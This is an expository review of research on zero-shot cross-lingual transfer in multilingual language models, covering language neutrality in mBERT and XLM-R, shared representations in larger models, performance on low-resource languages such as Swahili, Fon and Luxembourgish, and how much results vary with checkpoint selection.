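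Deshpande and colleagues also measured how often a token's nearest neighbour in the other language was its true counterpart. Across seven variants of their changed-script models, this alignment score had a rank correlation with transfer of 0.94 on XNLI, 0.93 on name tagging and 0.89 on part-of-speech tagging. They conclude that pretraining should align token vectors deliberately, for example with bilingual dictionaries. The correlations are strong, but seven artificial cases don't show that better alignment causes better transfer, since whatever makes a pair of languages easy to align may also make transfer easy.

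### How close translations are

The most direct test of neutrality leaves out classifiers for a task and compares the vectors themselves. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, started from a hypothesis that goes back to Pires and colleagues, that the vector *h* of a sentence is the sum of two parts:

$$h = l + m$$

The language part *l* is the same for every sentence in a language, and the meaning part *m* is the same for a sentence and all its translations.

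If this is right, the average of many sentence vectors from one language, called the centroid, estimates *l*. Differences in meaning largely cancel out, and whatever is common to the language, such as its frequent function words, remains. Subtracting the centroid from each vector (centring) should then leave mostly meaning. This requires no translations, but it does require knowing each sentence's language.

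Libovický and colleagues tried this on sentence retrieval. Given a sentence in one language, a program picks the sentence with the closest vector from 3,000 in another, and succeeds if that is the translation. Guessing would succeed once in 3,000 attempts. They compared mBERT and XLM-R with static word vectors, which give each word one vector regardless of context and had been aligned across languages using bilingual dictionaries. They also fitted a linear projection from each language into the English space, using 500 to 3,000 translated sentences per language pair. The table gives the average accuracy over 30 language combinations.

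| Sentence vectors | Static word vectors | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 11.3% | 77.6% | 88.3% |
| Centred | 49.6% | 83.8% | 92.3% |
| Projected into the English space | 65.0% | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The encoders place translations close together without any parallel text, and do so much more reliably than vectors built for that purpose. Centring helps, but a fitted projection helps mBERT far more. If languages differed only by a constant, as the additive hypothesis holds, centring would do nearly as well as a projection, so the hypothesis is incomplete.

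Matching individual words is harder than finding a translated sentence, because a few distinctive words can be enough to identify the right one. For each pair of translated sentences, Libovický and colleagues linked the words so that every word had at least one link and the total distance between linked vectors was as small as possible. With mBERT's vectors, this method reached an F1 of 0.738 for English and Czech, compared with 0.692 for FastAlign and 0.729 for Efmaral, two standard programs trained on a million parallel sentences. mBERT also did better than both on German and French, but worse than Efmaral on Swedish and Romanian.

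The vectors also carry a lot of information about a sentence's language. Libovický and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the language of Wikipedia sentences in 73 languages. It was right 96.0% of the time with mBERT's vectors, while the language-identification tool fastText, trained on the same data, reached 91.8%. Centring lowered the accuracy with mBERT's vectors to 85.3%, still far above the 1.4% expected from guessing. XLM-R's results were similar, 95.0% before centring and 84.6% after. With the static word vectors, centring lowered accuracy from 99.5% to chance. A constant therefore accounts for all the language information that a linear classifier can find in the static vectors, but only a small part of it in mBERT's.

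In an earlier version of this work, *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019) reported that centring reduced language identification accuracy to 28.5%, and concluded that the identity of a language is approximately a constant shift. The 2020 figure makes that conclusion hard to maintain, although the shift is clearly part of what separates languages.

The distance between vectors also reflects meaning only roughly. In the 2020 experiments, Libovický and colleagues tested whether the distance between an English sentence and its machine translation into German could predict how much editing the translation would need. The correlation was 0.005 with centred mBERT vectors and 0.163 with projected ones. A model trained on the same vectors to predict the amount of editing reached 0.419. Natural language inference often depends on small differences in meaning,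 so an encoder that can find a translation among 3,000 sentences may not be good enough for XNLI.

### How transfer can work without neutrality

If a simple classifier can tell the language of a sentence 96% of the time, it may seem odd that zero-shot transfer works at all. The additive model explains why it can. Suppose for the moment that *h* = *l* + *m* holds exactly. A linear classifier with weights *w* and a constant *b* gives each sentence the score

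$$w \cdot h + b = w \cdot m + w \cdot l + b$$

In English training data *l* never varies, so *w* · *l* has the same value for every example and acts as part of the constant. Training on English therefore neither rewards nor penalises the classifier for how its weights respond to *l*. For a translation, *m* is the same and only *l* changes:

$$\text{score}_{\text{target}} = \text{score}_{\text{English}} + w \cdot (l_{\text{target}} - l_{\text{English}})$$

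If a sentence's representation in the target language differs from that of its English translation by the same vector every time, a linear classifier gives it the score of its English translation plus a constant shift. That shift is zero if the classifier gives no weight to the vector's direction, however far apart the two languages' representations are.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose that vectors have two coordinates, (*x*, *y*), and that the language part is (0, 2) for English and (0, −2) for the target language. A classifier labels a film review favourable if *x* + 0.5*y* − 1 is above zero. In the table, reviews A and B are favourable and C is not.

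| Review | Meaning part | English vector | English score | Target vector | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | 1.5 | (1, −1) | −0.5 |
| B | (3, 0) | (3, 2) | 3.0 | (3, −2) | 1.0 |
| C | (−4, −1) | (−4, 1) | −4.5 | (−4, −3) | −6.5 |

The classifier labels all three reviews correctly in English. In the target language, each score drops by 2, because 0.5 × (−2 − 2) = −2. Review B's English score was high enough to stay above zero after the drop, but review A's was not, so the classifier now labels A unfavourable. With more than two labels, the same kind of error occurs when the shift raises a wrong label's score above the right label's.

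Centring corrects the error. The three meaning parts add up to zero, so the average of the target vectors is (0, −2). Subtracting it and adding the English average, (0, 2), changes review A's vector from (1, −1) back to (1, 3), and its score returns to 1.5.

A classifier that uses only *x* as its score would have needed no repair. It gives the reviews 1, 3 and −4 in both languages and labels all of them correctly, even though the language of every review can still be identified from *y*, which is positive in English and negative in the target language. The two classifiers are equally accurate on the English reviews, so English data gives no reason to prefer the one that transfers. This is one way two models with the same English accuracy can differ in another language.

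Centring can also do harm, because the average reflects the sentences' meaning as well as their language. If the target-language centroid were computed only from reviews A and B, both favourable, it would be (2, −1.5), and subtracting it would remove some of what makes them favourable. Review A would end up at (−1, 2.5) with a score of −0.75, which is wrong again. A centroid is reliable only when the sentences averaged in each language have about the same mix of content.

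This model is too simple. The classifier could still identify languages after centring, and projection improved retrieval much more than centring did, so languages must also differ in how they encode meaning. The resulting error varies from sentence to sentence, so a constant correction cannot remove it.

### What a zero-shot score says about neutrality

Libovický and colleagues argue that zero-shot scores are a poor measure of neutrality because a low score may come from the training procedure. Researchers usually stop fine-tuning when accuracy on English development data begins to fall, which may be too late for the target language. By then the classifier may rely on features peculiar to English. Libovický and colleagues suspect that this problem is worse for richer representations, since they contain more such features.

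A high score isn't conclusive either. In the film-review example, the classifier that used *x* alone transferred perfectly between languages that were easy to tell apart. Libovický and colleagues point out that a model can extract the information it needs for a task without representing similar things similarly in different languages. They therefore prefer tests such as retrieval and word alignment, which compare vectors directly and train no classifier on English.

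Preferring direct tests such as retrieval is reasonable if the aim is to describe the pretrained encoder. But retrieval depends on every direction in which two vectors differ, while a classifier depends on only a few, so an encoder can score poorly on retrieval and still transfer well. Direct tests therefore can't replace a zero-shot experiment for someone who wants to know how well a particular classifier will work in Swahili.

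The direct tests also measure the encoder before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can change both *l* and *m*. Libovický and colleagues tested UDify, a version of mBERT fine-tuned to parse sentences and analyse word forms in 75 languages. Sentence retrieval fell from 77.6% to 31.4%. Centring raised it to only 56.4%, while a fitted projection raised it to 90.6%. Most of the information about meaning was still there, but the model no longer encoded it in matching ways across languages. Language identification stayed at 95.9%.

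UDify's results on parsing languages without training data suggest that fine-tuning made mBERT represent grammar more similarly across languages. Language neutrality therefore seems to depend on the kind of information, and training for one task can increase it for grammar while reducing it for meaning. UDify was trained on many languages at once, so its results don't directly show the effects of fine-tuning on English, which can also make a model lose some of what it has learned about other languages.

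Trying to train the language information out of mBERT didn't help much. Libovický and colleagues continued its pretraining while penalising the model whenever a classifier identified the language from its vectors. A new classifier trained on the averaged token vectors still identified the language 95.1% of the time, and retrieval fell slightly to 75.5%.

### Shared representations in large language models

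Most of this evidence comes from encoders from 2019 and 2020. Later work has looked for shared representations in large language models, which generate text one token at a time and have far more parameters.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that these models map different languages, along with code, arithmetic, images and sound, into a shared space in their middle layers. They tested this on 5,260 English sentences with Chinese translations, using four models with about seven or eight billion parameters each. A sentence and its translation had more similar vectors than unrelated sentences did, and the difference was largest in the middle layers.

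They also looked at which language the middle layers resemble. A language model ends with a table that converts its last vector into a probability for every token. The "logit lens" applies this table to the vector from an earlier layer. While Llama-3 read Chinese text, its vectors between about layer 17 and layer 31 were closer to the English word for what came next than to the Chinese word. Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, leaned towards Chinese in its middle layers even when the text was English. BLOOM, whose training data were more balanced, did not clearly lean towards either language. The lean therefore seems to reflect the main language of the training data.

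Similar vectors across languages might be a by-product that doesn't affect the output, so Wu, Yu and colleagues tested whether changing the vectors changes what the model writes. They took the difference between Llama-3's internal vectors for "Good" and "Bad" and added it to the model's vectors while it continued Spanish or Chinese texts. The English words changed the sentiment of the continuations about as effectively as "Bueno" and "Malo" did in Spanish, with little loss of fluency. This is some of the best evidence that models rely on a shared representation, because it shows that the representation affects the output. The experiment covered only sentiment, in two languages with plenty of training text.

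Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) analyses the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as "features", patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept. When researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same features for smallness and for opposites were active each time. These activated a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, made the model give a synonym in each language. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, so sharing may increase with size. Anthropic cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may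 be an artefact of the tools.

More recent studies qualify the idea that middle layers are shared across languages. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) ran parallel Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences through Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. In the first, middle and last layers, at least 98% of the sentences in each language were closest to that language's average representation. A classifier trained on more than 200 languages could also easily identify the language from every layer. They take this as evidence against a strict division between language-specific outer layers and language-neutral middle ones.

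This conflicts less with the semantic hub than it seems to. In the additive model, distance to a language's average mostly measures the language part, *l*, while comparing translations with unrelated sentences in the same language mostly measures the meaning part, *m*. A middle layer can have both a strong language part and a shared meaning part, as does mBERT's eighth layer, its best for sentence retrieval. Llama 3.2 1B is also small, and Anthropic's comparison suggests that small models share less across languages.

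The finding that models lean towards English is less secure. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several probes to the same internal vectors in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The logit lens pointed to English much more often than a probe that learns where each language's vectors lie and checks which region a new vector falls in. Some of the apparent English therefore comes from reading the middle layers through a table meant for the last one. This objection doesn't apply to the sentiment experiment, which doesn't use the logit lens. The paper also found a weaker lean in models with broader multilingual training, such as Aya-23 and Apertus, than in Llama-2.

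Languages don't share these representations equally. *I play of the cello* (2026) summarises earlier findings that languages with similar grammar are more likely to share representations, and that the shared ones may lean towards English or other languages common in the training data. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on a balanced mixture of languages rely on several of their main languages.

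The evidence for low-resource languages is thinner and less encouraging. Wu, Yu and colleagues worked with English, Chinese and Spanish, and Anthropic's example used English, French and Chinese, none of them low-resource. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) cut short a model's written reasoning to see how much of the problem it had already solved internally, and compared the results across languages with different amounts of data. This internal reasoning was strong in high-resource languages on easier tasks and weak in low-resource ones. The models' internal vectors moved towards an English-centred path through the layers, most clearly for high-resource languages and for problems that the models solved correctly.

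Plausibly, a model trained on little text in a language often fails to map the words to the shared representation. Centring can't repair this, because it corrects only *l*. If the encoder misrepresents the meaning of a Swahili sentence, the error is in *m*.

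## How well does transfer reach languages with little training text?

Benchmarks give little evidence about the languages with the least text, because they mostly leave those languages out. Hu and colleagues chose XTREME's 40 languages from the 100 with the most Wikipedia articles, since an encoder needs a fair amount of text in a language to learn it. They also chose for variety, and the 40 languages come from 12 families. But even the language ranked hundredth has more Wikipedia articles than over 98% of the world's languages.

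Individual tasks cover fewer languages than the benchmark totals suggest. Only three of XTREME-R's ten tasks cover more than 15 languages, according to *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* (Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues, 2024). The paper classifies a language as low-resource if it supplied less than 0.1% of XLM-R's pretraining data. This criterion is stricter than that of Agrawal and colleagues, whose low-resource languages include Hindi and Urdu. Thirty languages in the 2024 study fall below the 0.1% threshold, and XNLI includes only one of them, Swahili.

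### Drops on five tasks

*From Zero to Hero* (Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) measured how much accuracy models lose when they are fine-tuned on English and tested on other languages. It covered 21 target languages and five tasks. Three tasks concern the form of a sentence: parsing (finding which word each word depends on), tagging parts of speech, and tagging names. The other two, XNLI and XQuAD, require some understanding of a text's meaning. The study used mBERT for all five tasks and also used the smaller "base" version of XLM-R for XNLI and XQuAD.

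On parsing, part-of-speech tagging and named entity recognition, the drop from the English score ranges from almost nothing to more than half. In Italian, mBERT loses 10.6, 6.0 and 0.8 points on the three tasks, respectively. In Japanese, it loses 55.4, 47.3 and 51.1. A language that is hard for one task is not always hard for another. In Finnish, mBERT loses 26.7 points on parsing but only 0.9 on named entity recognition.

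The table shows the points lost on the two understanding tasks. XQuAD doesn't include Urdu or Swahili.

| Language | XNLI, mBERT | XNLI, XLM-R | XQuAD, mBERT | XQuAD, XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *English score* | *82.8* | *84.3* | *71.1* | *72.5* |
| Spanish | 8.1 | 5.8 | 16.6 | 14.5 |
| Russian | 13.5 | 9.0 | 19.2 | 15.4 |
| Chinese | 13.6 | 11.0 | 22.9 | 26.2 |
| Thai | 28.1 | 12.3 | 43.2 | 14.8 |
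| Hindi | 21.3 | 14.2 | 28.6 | 22.8 |
| Urdu | 23.4 | 17.3 | – | – |
| Swahili | 33.0 | 20.2 | – | – |

Swahili loses the most accuracy on XNLI with both models, though faulty human translations exaggerate some of these drops. Relatedness to English doesn't explain the order of the languages. Russian, Hindi and Urdu are in the same language family as English, but Chinese, which is not, loses about as much as Russian and less than Hindi or Urdu.

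### Similarity to English and amount of text

Lauscher and colleagues looked for properties of the target languages that go with a large drop in score. They used a database of language features to compute each language's similarity to English in grammar, sound patterns, inventory of sounds, family and location, and also considered how much text in the language each model was pretrained on. The table gives the correlations of two of these measures with zero-shot scores, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

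| Task and model | Grammatical similarity to English | Amount of pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing, mBERT | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Parts of speech, mBERT | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Names, mBERT | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| XNLI, mBERT | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| XNLI, XLM-R | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| XQuAD, mBERT | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| XQuAD, XLM-R | 0.69 | 0.81 |

They then fitted a linear formula to predict each language's score from all the properties, using only the data from the other languages. For parsing and parts of speech, the formula relied almost entirely on grammatical similarity. For XNLI with XLM-R, it gave about equal weight to grammatical similarity and amount of text, and its predictions were off by 2.0 points on average. For XQuAD with mBERT, it used only the amount of text.

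Lauscher and colleagues attribute the difference to what each task requires. Tagging and parsing need fairly simple knowledge of structure, while inference and question answering need a detailed understanding of meaning, which a model can acquire only from a lot of text. Word order illustrates the point about parsing. A parser fine-tuned on English learns from examples in which the verb usually comes before its object. Japanese puts the verb last, and pretraining on more Japanese text wouldn't change the English examples the parser learned from.

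The explanation is plausible, but the correlations support it less clearly than the summary suggests. The amount of text correlates about as strongly with parsing scores (0.75) as with XNLI scores (0.77 and 0.70). For XQuAD with XLM-R, the formula includes only similarity of sound patterns. XLM-R has no information about how languages sound, so that measure must be a proxy for something else. Each formula is also based on only 11 to 14 languages, and those closest to English tend to have the most text, so the effects of similarity and amount of text are hard to separate.

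Comparing XLM-R and mBERT on the same language better separates the effect of training text from that of similarity to English, which is the same for both models. XLM-R was trained on far more Swahili and Thai text than mBERT. Its XNLI drop is 12.8 points smaller than mBERT's for Swahili and 15.8 points smaller for Thai, but only 2.3 points smaller for Spanish, for which both models had plenty of text. XLM-R is also a better model in other ways, but a general improvement should have helped Spanish as well. Most of the extra gain for Thai and Swahili therefore probably comes from the additional text.

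### Languages that the model has never trained on

XLM-R was pretrained on at least 1.6 GiB of text in every XNLI language. To test it on languages with less, Choenni and colleagues translated the English XNLI test set with NLLB, Meta's translation model for about 200 languages. They fine-tuned XLM-R on the English training data and tested it on 196 languages and varieties, 106 of which they classed as absent from its pretraining data.

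The table gives results for XLM-R base, which scored 84.1% in English. Guessing would score 33.3%. Translation quality is measured by chrF++, a score based on the overlap in short sequences of characters and words between a machine translation and a human one. Choenni and colleagues calculated it on 100 sentences per language from a separate collection.

| Language | Share of XLM-R's pretraining data | Translation quality | XNLI accuracy |
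|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1% or more | 54.7 | 79.9% |
| German | 1% or more | 61.7 | 77.4% |
| Swahili | under 0.1% | 62.3 | 68.0% |
| Hausa | under 0.1% | 53.8 | 61.7% |
| Dari | none | 44.2 | 76.5% |
| Venetian | none | 47.3 | 70.1% |
| Luxembourgish | none | 54.1 | 46.3% |
| Maltese | none | 63.7 | 39.7% |
| Māori | none | 46.9 | 38.0% |
| Fon (spoken in Benin) | none | 20.6 | 37.5% |

Choenni and colleagues describe performance on the absent languages as relatively high, because the larger version of XLM-R averages 18 points above guessing on them. That average includes languages whose close relatives have plenty of text in XLM-R's training data, such as Dari, a variety of Persian, and Venetian, which is close to Italian. Several spoken varieties of Arabic also count as absent and score above 60%. But 52 of the 106 absent languages score below 40% with XLM-R base, including Igbo,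 Yoruba and Kinyarwanda, which have millions of speakers each. A score of 37.5% on 5,010 items is too far above the 33.3% expected from guessing to be luck, but a system that performs at this level is useless in practice.

Poor translation also lowers scores on machine-translated tests. If NLLB garbles a Fon sentence, even a fluent reader of Fon could get the item wrong, so the Fon score doesn't show how many of the errors are due to XLM-R. Choenni and colleagues compared scores on machine and human translations and found an average difference of 2.6 points. On Swahili, the larger XLM-R did better on the machine-translated test (74%) than on the human-translated one (70%). But this comparison is possible only for languages that already have a human-translated test, and NLLB probably translates those languages best.

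Maltese provides stronger evidence. NLLB's translation quality is higher for Maltese than for Spanish, and both use the Latin alphabet, yet XLM-R scores 40 points lower on Maltese. Luxembourgish and Spanish have almost the same translation quality and are 34 points apart. In these two cases the cause is mostly the encoder. (The quality scores are unreliable across writing systems. Chinese gets only 17.0, below Fon, although XLM-R labels 69.6% of the Chinese items correctly.)

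*AmericasNLI* (Ebrahimi, Mager and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem of bad machine translation by using human translators. It extends XNLI to ten indigenous languages of the Americas, including Aymara, Guaraní and Quechua, none of which were in XLM-R's pretraining data. Zero-shot accuracy averaged between 38% and 39%. On the machine-translated tests, XLM-R base scored 38.8% in Aymara, 40.6% in Guaraní and 37.9% in Quechua. Scores on the two kinds of test are close, so bad translation is unlikely to be the main reason they are low. Continuing XLM-R's pretraining on text in each target language raised the average in *AmericasNLI* to about 44%.

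How much the standard benchmarks mislead therefore depends on whether the model trained on any text in the language. For the 30 low-resource languages that XLM-R did train on, Choenni and colleagues found that existing tests overstate its accuracy only slightly. The larger XLM-R scored 74.4% on Swahili, the one such language in XNLI, and averaged 71.9% over all 30. On XCOPA, a test of everyday cause and effect in 11 languages, the corresponding figures were 66.4% and 61.7%. A Swahili score is a fair guide to accuracy in Hausa or Somali, which XLM-R trained on, but a very poor guide to accuracy in Igbo or Fon, which it did not.

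Choenni and colleagues also question whether random guessing is a demanding enough baseline. They trained a small, older type of network on the English data, using word vectors that other researchers had aligned across languages. It scored 68.1% in Arabic and 72.9% in Bulgarian, compared with 73.8% and 79.0% for XLM-R base. They conclude that large-scale pretraining has brought disproportionately small gains for languages with less data. This is a useful warning about how easy XNLI is, but XLM-R had substantial pretraining text in all 16 languages they tested the small network on, so the comparison doesn't show what pretraining does for the languages with the least text.

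### Is a complete lack of labelled data realistic?

Every language in these benchmarks has labelled data. To test models on Swahili, the XNLI team had to produce thousands of labelled Swahili pairs. A developer with that many pairs would probably use some for training, and a developer with none couldn't check whether the system worked. Zero-shot transfer will remain useful because nobody is going to annotate data for every task in thousands of languages. But for a developer with one target language, the more practical question is how much a small amount of annotation would help.

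Lauscher and colleagues fine-tuned on the full English training set, then on a few examples in the target language. They used the longest available sentences for parsing and part-of-speech tagging, and random examples for the other tasks. The table gives the average score over the target languages.

| Task and model | No examples | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing, mBERT | 59.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 | 85.7 |
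| Parts of speech, mBERT | 72.7 | 86.1 | 90.9 | 94.2 |
| Names, mBERT | 78.3 | 86.1 | 90.0 | 92.4 |
| XNLI, mBERT | 65.9 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 68.2 |
| XNLI, XLM-R | 73.3 | 73.7 | 75.0 | 75.8 |

Ten parsed sentences add an average of 14.5 points to parsing scores, and 30 to 40 points for Arabic and Japanese. The gains are largest where zero-shot transfer is worst. Swedish, which is close to English and starts from a high score, barely improves. The 14.5-point average comes from using the ten longest sentences, while the ten shortest add only 0.3 points. For recognizing names, random sentences work better than long ones, possibly because long sentences contain few names relative to their length.

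On XNLI, by contrast, ten examples have no effect and a hundred make mBERT slightly worse. XQuAD lies in between, with ten annotated articles adding 4.6 points for mBERT and 2.1 for XLM-R. Part of the reason may be that examples from different tasks carry different amounts of information. A long parsed sentence shows dozens of relations between words in the target language, and the same patterns recur across sentences. An XNLI pair has only one label, and ten pairs can't teach a model the meanings of words it didn't learn in pretraining.

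These examples can be cheap. Using prices from earlier annotation projects, Lauscher and colleagues estimate that ten parsed sentences cost $3 to $5, 1,000 XNLI pairs about $10, and part-of-speech tags for 1,000 tweets about $73. The prices come mostly from work on English, for which paid annotators are easy to find online, and Lauscher and colleagues acknowledge that annotation may be a serious obstacle for smaller languages. But they mention an earlier project on Kinyarwanda and Malagasy, which showed that about 100 sentences can be tagged for parts of speech even in such languages. In their own experiments, 100 random sentences raised part-of-speech accuracy by 15.5 points on average.

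Few-shot transfer works well for tasks about sentence form. It helps much less with tasks about meaning, where the lack of pretraining text hurts low-resource languages most.

### Translating the data instead

Machine translation can supply training examples in the target language without annotators. On XNLI, translated training data helps more than a thousand labelled pairs do, judging by how much it improved Turc and colleagues' mBERT on Swahili and Thai.

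Translate-train also did best in *AmericasNLI*. The translation systems for the ten languages were poor, but fine-tuning XLM-R on their output raised average accuracy to about 49%, compared with 44% for continued pretraining and under 39% for plain zero-shot transfer. This was still about 35 points below XLM-R's English accuracy.

Translate-test may suit some of the absent languages better. XLM-R overtook it on Swahili, but only after training on a good deal of Swahili text. NLLB covers about twice as many languages as XLM-R, including Maltese, which it translates well. Translating Maltese items into English first would give XLM-R input in its best language. Choenni and colleagues didn't run this comparison, and their data wouldn't allow a fair one because NLLB produced the Maltese items by translating them from English. Translating them back would be easier than translating what a Maltese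 speaker wrote.

A recent comparison of the alternatives comes from sentiment analysis. Fehle, Hellwig and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot to Full-Resource*, worked with restaurant reviews in English and six other European languages. The models had to decide which aspects of a restaurant a review comments on, such as food or service, and whether each comment is favourable. Each language had 1,162 training examples. For a target language without training data of its own, they compared three substitutes:

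- the training sets of the six other languages, without translation;
- a machine translation of the English set into the target language;
- "code-switched" data, made up of the English sentences, their translations, and versions that mix the two languages.

With mBERT, the average F1 over the six target languages was 47.6 after fine-tuning on untranslated data, 48.4 on translated data and 50.9 on code-switched data. Fine-tuning on only 1,162 examples in the target language gave 59.0, well above all three, which differed little from one another. The code-switched set contains several versions of every sentence, so its advantage may come partly from its size.

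Larger models transferred better. LLaMA 3.1, a generative model with eight billion parameters, scored 79.4 on Spanish after fine-tuning on Spanish reviews, 77.4 after fine-tuning on the other languages, and 74.4 after fine-tuning on translations. The gap widened when the task also required finding the exact words each opinion refers to. On that task, a system built on mT5 scored 46.5 in German without German training data and 48.1 with it, but in Russian it scored only 18.5 without Russian training data and 49.7 with it.

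Fehle and colleagues also gave Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model, up to 50 labelled examples in its prompt, with no fine-tuning. This raised the average F1 by about 4 points on the simpler task and 18 on the harder one, compared with a prompt without examples. As with parsing, a few examples help most when the answer has a complicated format.

All six target languages are European and have plenty of text, and Fehle and colleagues call for tests on low-resource languages. The untranslated condition also differs from the usual transfer from English because it uses training data in six languages. Still, if real training data beats every substitute by 8 points or more for mBERT in languages like Spanish and German, the substitutes are unlikely to do better in a language that mBERT handles less well.

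### Luxembourgish, a favourable case

Luxembourgish ought to be an easy language for transfer. It is closely related to German, has borrowed many words from French, and uses the Latin alphabet. It has only about 400,000 speakers, but it is an official language with a standard spelling, a public dictionary, news sites and its own Wikipedia. Igbo and Yoruba each have at least 50 times as many speakers but fewer Wikipedia articles. In *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) suggest that Luxembourgish may show roughly the best that transfer can do for a low-resource language. They call this a theoretical approximation, since some of its presumed advantages, such as official status, have not been shown to affect model performance.

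Transfer to Luxembourgish still works poorly in practice. XLM-R base labels 46.3% of the machine-translated XNLI items correctly, compared with 77.4% in German. Philippy and colleagues report that even large commercial models are noticeably less fluent in Luxembourgish than in neighbouring languages and often confuse it with German.

Closeness to German seems to help much more once a model has trained on some Luxembourgish. Aya-101, a 13-billion-parameter model built on mT5, had a little Luxembourgish in its pretraining data. Choenni and colleagues tested it on a simplified XNLI, in which it only had to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, and it scored 77.8% in Luxembourgish and 78.4% in German. This test isn't demanding, since always answering "no" would score 66.7%. On XCOPA, where guessing scores 50%, Aya-101 scored 81.2% in Luxembourgish and 89.8% in German. The larger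 XLM-R scored 57.0% in Luxembourgish on XCOPA, though the two models also differ in size and training.

The obvious remedy is more Luxembourgish data, especially sentences paired with translations, which developers can use to align a model's representations or train a translation system. Several large collections list English–Luxembourgish pairs. Philippy and colleagues ran a language-identification program on the supposedly Luxembourgish sentences in four of them, sampling 100,000 pairs from each of the two largest.

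| Collection | Share not identified as Luxembourgish |
|---|---|
| WikiMatrix | 0.77% |
| NLLB | 21.39% |
| KDE4 | 70.05% |
| CCMatrix | 99.42% |

A language identification program found almost no Luxembourgish in the sentence pairs labelled Luxembourgish in CCMatrix, a collection gathered automatically from the web. The program can make mistakes, particularly between languages as close as Luxembourgish and German, but it accepted more than 99% of the text labelled Luxembourgish in WikiMatrix, so it doesn't simply reject the language. Counting the pairs in these collections would give a large overestimate of the available data. Even in many of the pairs that do contain Luxembourgish, the two sentences are only loosely related in meaning.

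Collecting better data required knowledge of the particular source. A Luxembourgish news provider publishes in Luxembourgish, French and English, but on separate websites with different layouts, and not every article appears in all three languages. Automatic collection tools that look for matching pages on one site therefore miss these articles. In earlier work, Philippy and colleagues matched whole articles by meaning, considering only those published within three days of each other, and then matched sentences within them.

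The type of labelled data matters as well. A common way to sort texts by topic without labelled examples is to fine-tune a model on inference data like XNLI's and then ask whether a text entails a sentence such as "This text is about politics." This worked poorly for Luxembourgish, whether the inference data was in English, French, German or Luxembourgish itself. Training the model to recognise synonyms and translations from a Luxembourgish dictionary worked better. Philippy and colleagues argue that inference requires a finer understanding of the language than the model has, so the model gains little from training on it. If they are right, inference, the usual benchmark task, is a poor source of training data for the languages that most need transfer.

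In one study of Luxembourgish, models given worked examples in a prompt did better when the instructions were in English, French or German and the answers in Luxembourgish than when the examples were entirely in Luxembourgish. The researchers don't conclude that developers should work in Luxembourgish alone. They think a small amount of good target-language data makes transfer work, and that transfer in turn makes that small amount useful.

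Lauscher and colleagues' results suggest that ten parsed sentences can improve a parser considerably, but even that small amount can be hard to find. The first collection of parsed Luxembourgish sentences, from 2024, still contains only 20, so training on ten would leave only ten for testing.

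## How much does the result depend on which checkpoint is chosen?

A language with only 20 parsed sentences has too few to set any aside for choosing among fine-tuning checkpoints. Strict zero-shot evaluation allows only English labels for that choice anyway, so the standard procedure is to score every checkpoint on the English development set, keep the best one and report its scores in the other languages. This assumes that a checkpoint that does better in English also does better in the target language.

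### Same model, same data, different scores

Keung and colleagues began with published results from four papers that had fine-tuned mBERT on the English part of MLDoc, a collection of news articles labeled by topic, and tested it on the other languages. The English scores range only from 93.2% to 94.2%, but the French scores differ by up to 10.4 points, the Chinese scores by up to 10.7, and the Japanese scores by up to 16.7. Three of the papers report the same English score, 94.2%, and those three include both the highest Japanese score (73.2%) and the lowest (56.5%).

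Different teams may have used different settings, so Keung and colleagues repeated the experiment. They fine-tuned mBERT ten times on each of two tasks, changing only the random seed, which determines, for example, the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples. In each run, they saved a checkpoint after every 2% of the training data and kept the one with the best English development score.

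| Test | Lowest of ten runs | Highest of ten runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MLDoc, English development set* | *96.8%* | *97.7%* | *0.9* |
| MLDoc, French | 63.4% | 78.4% | 15.0 |
| MLDoc, Japanese | 60.6% | 67.7% | 7.1 |
| MLDoc, Spanish | 77.7% | 82.3% | 4.6 |
| *XNLI, English development set* | *81.9%* | *82.8%* | *0.9* |
| XNLI, Thai | 51.0% | 55.3% | 4.3 |
| XNLI, Swahili | 47.8% | 50.9% | 3.1 |
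| XNLI, Turkish | 60.3% | 61.9% | 1.6 |

Scores also vary a lot between checkpoints of the same run. On MLDoc, English accuracy levels off while Spanish and Japanese accuracy continue to vary by several points. The English development set has 1,000 articles, so a difference of 0.9 points is nine articles, and selecting a checkpoint on this set means choosing between near-ties.

Keung and colleagues drew random pairs of checkpoints whose accuracy on the target test set differed by at least half a point, and counted how often the English development score differed in the same direction. Chance agreement is 50%. On XNLI, agreement was 88% for French and 76% for Spanish, but 44% for Swahili, 42% for Vietnamese and 35% for Turkish. A Turkish development set agreed with the Turkish test set 85% of the time. When two checkpoints differ in Turkish, the one with the higher English score is usually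 worse. Choosing the wrong checkpoint lowers accuracy only slightly in Turkish, where the ten runs ended within 1.6 points of each other, but more in Thai, where agreement was 56% and the runs were further apart.

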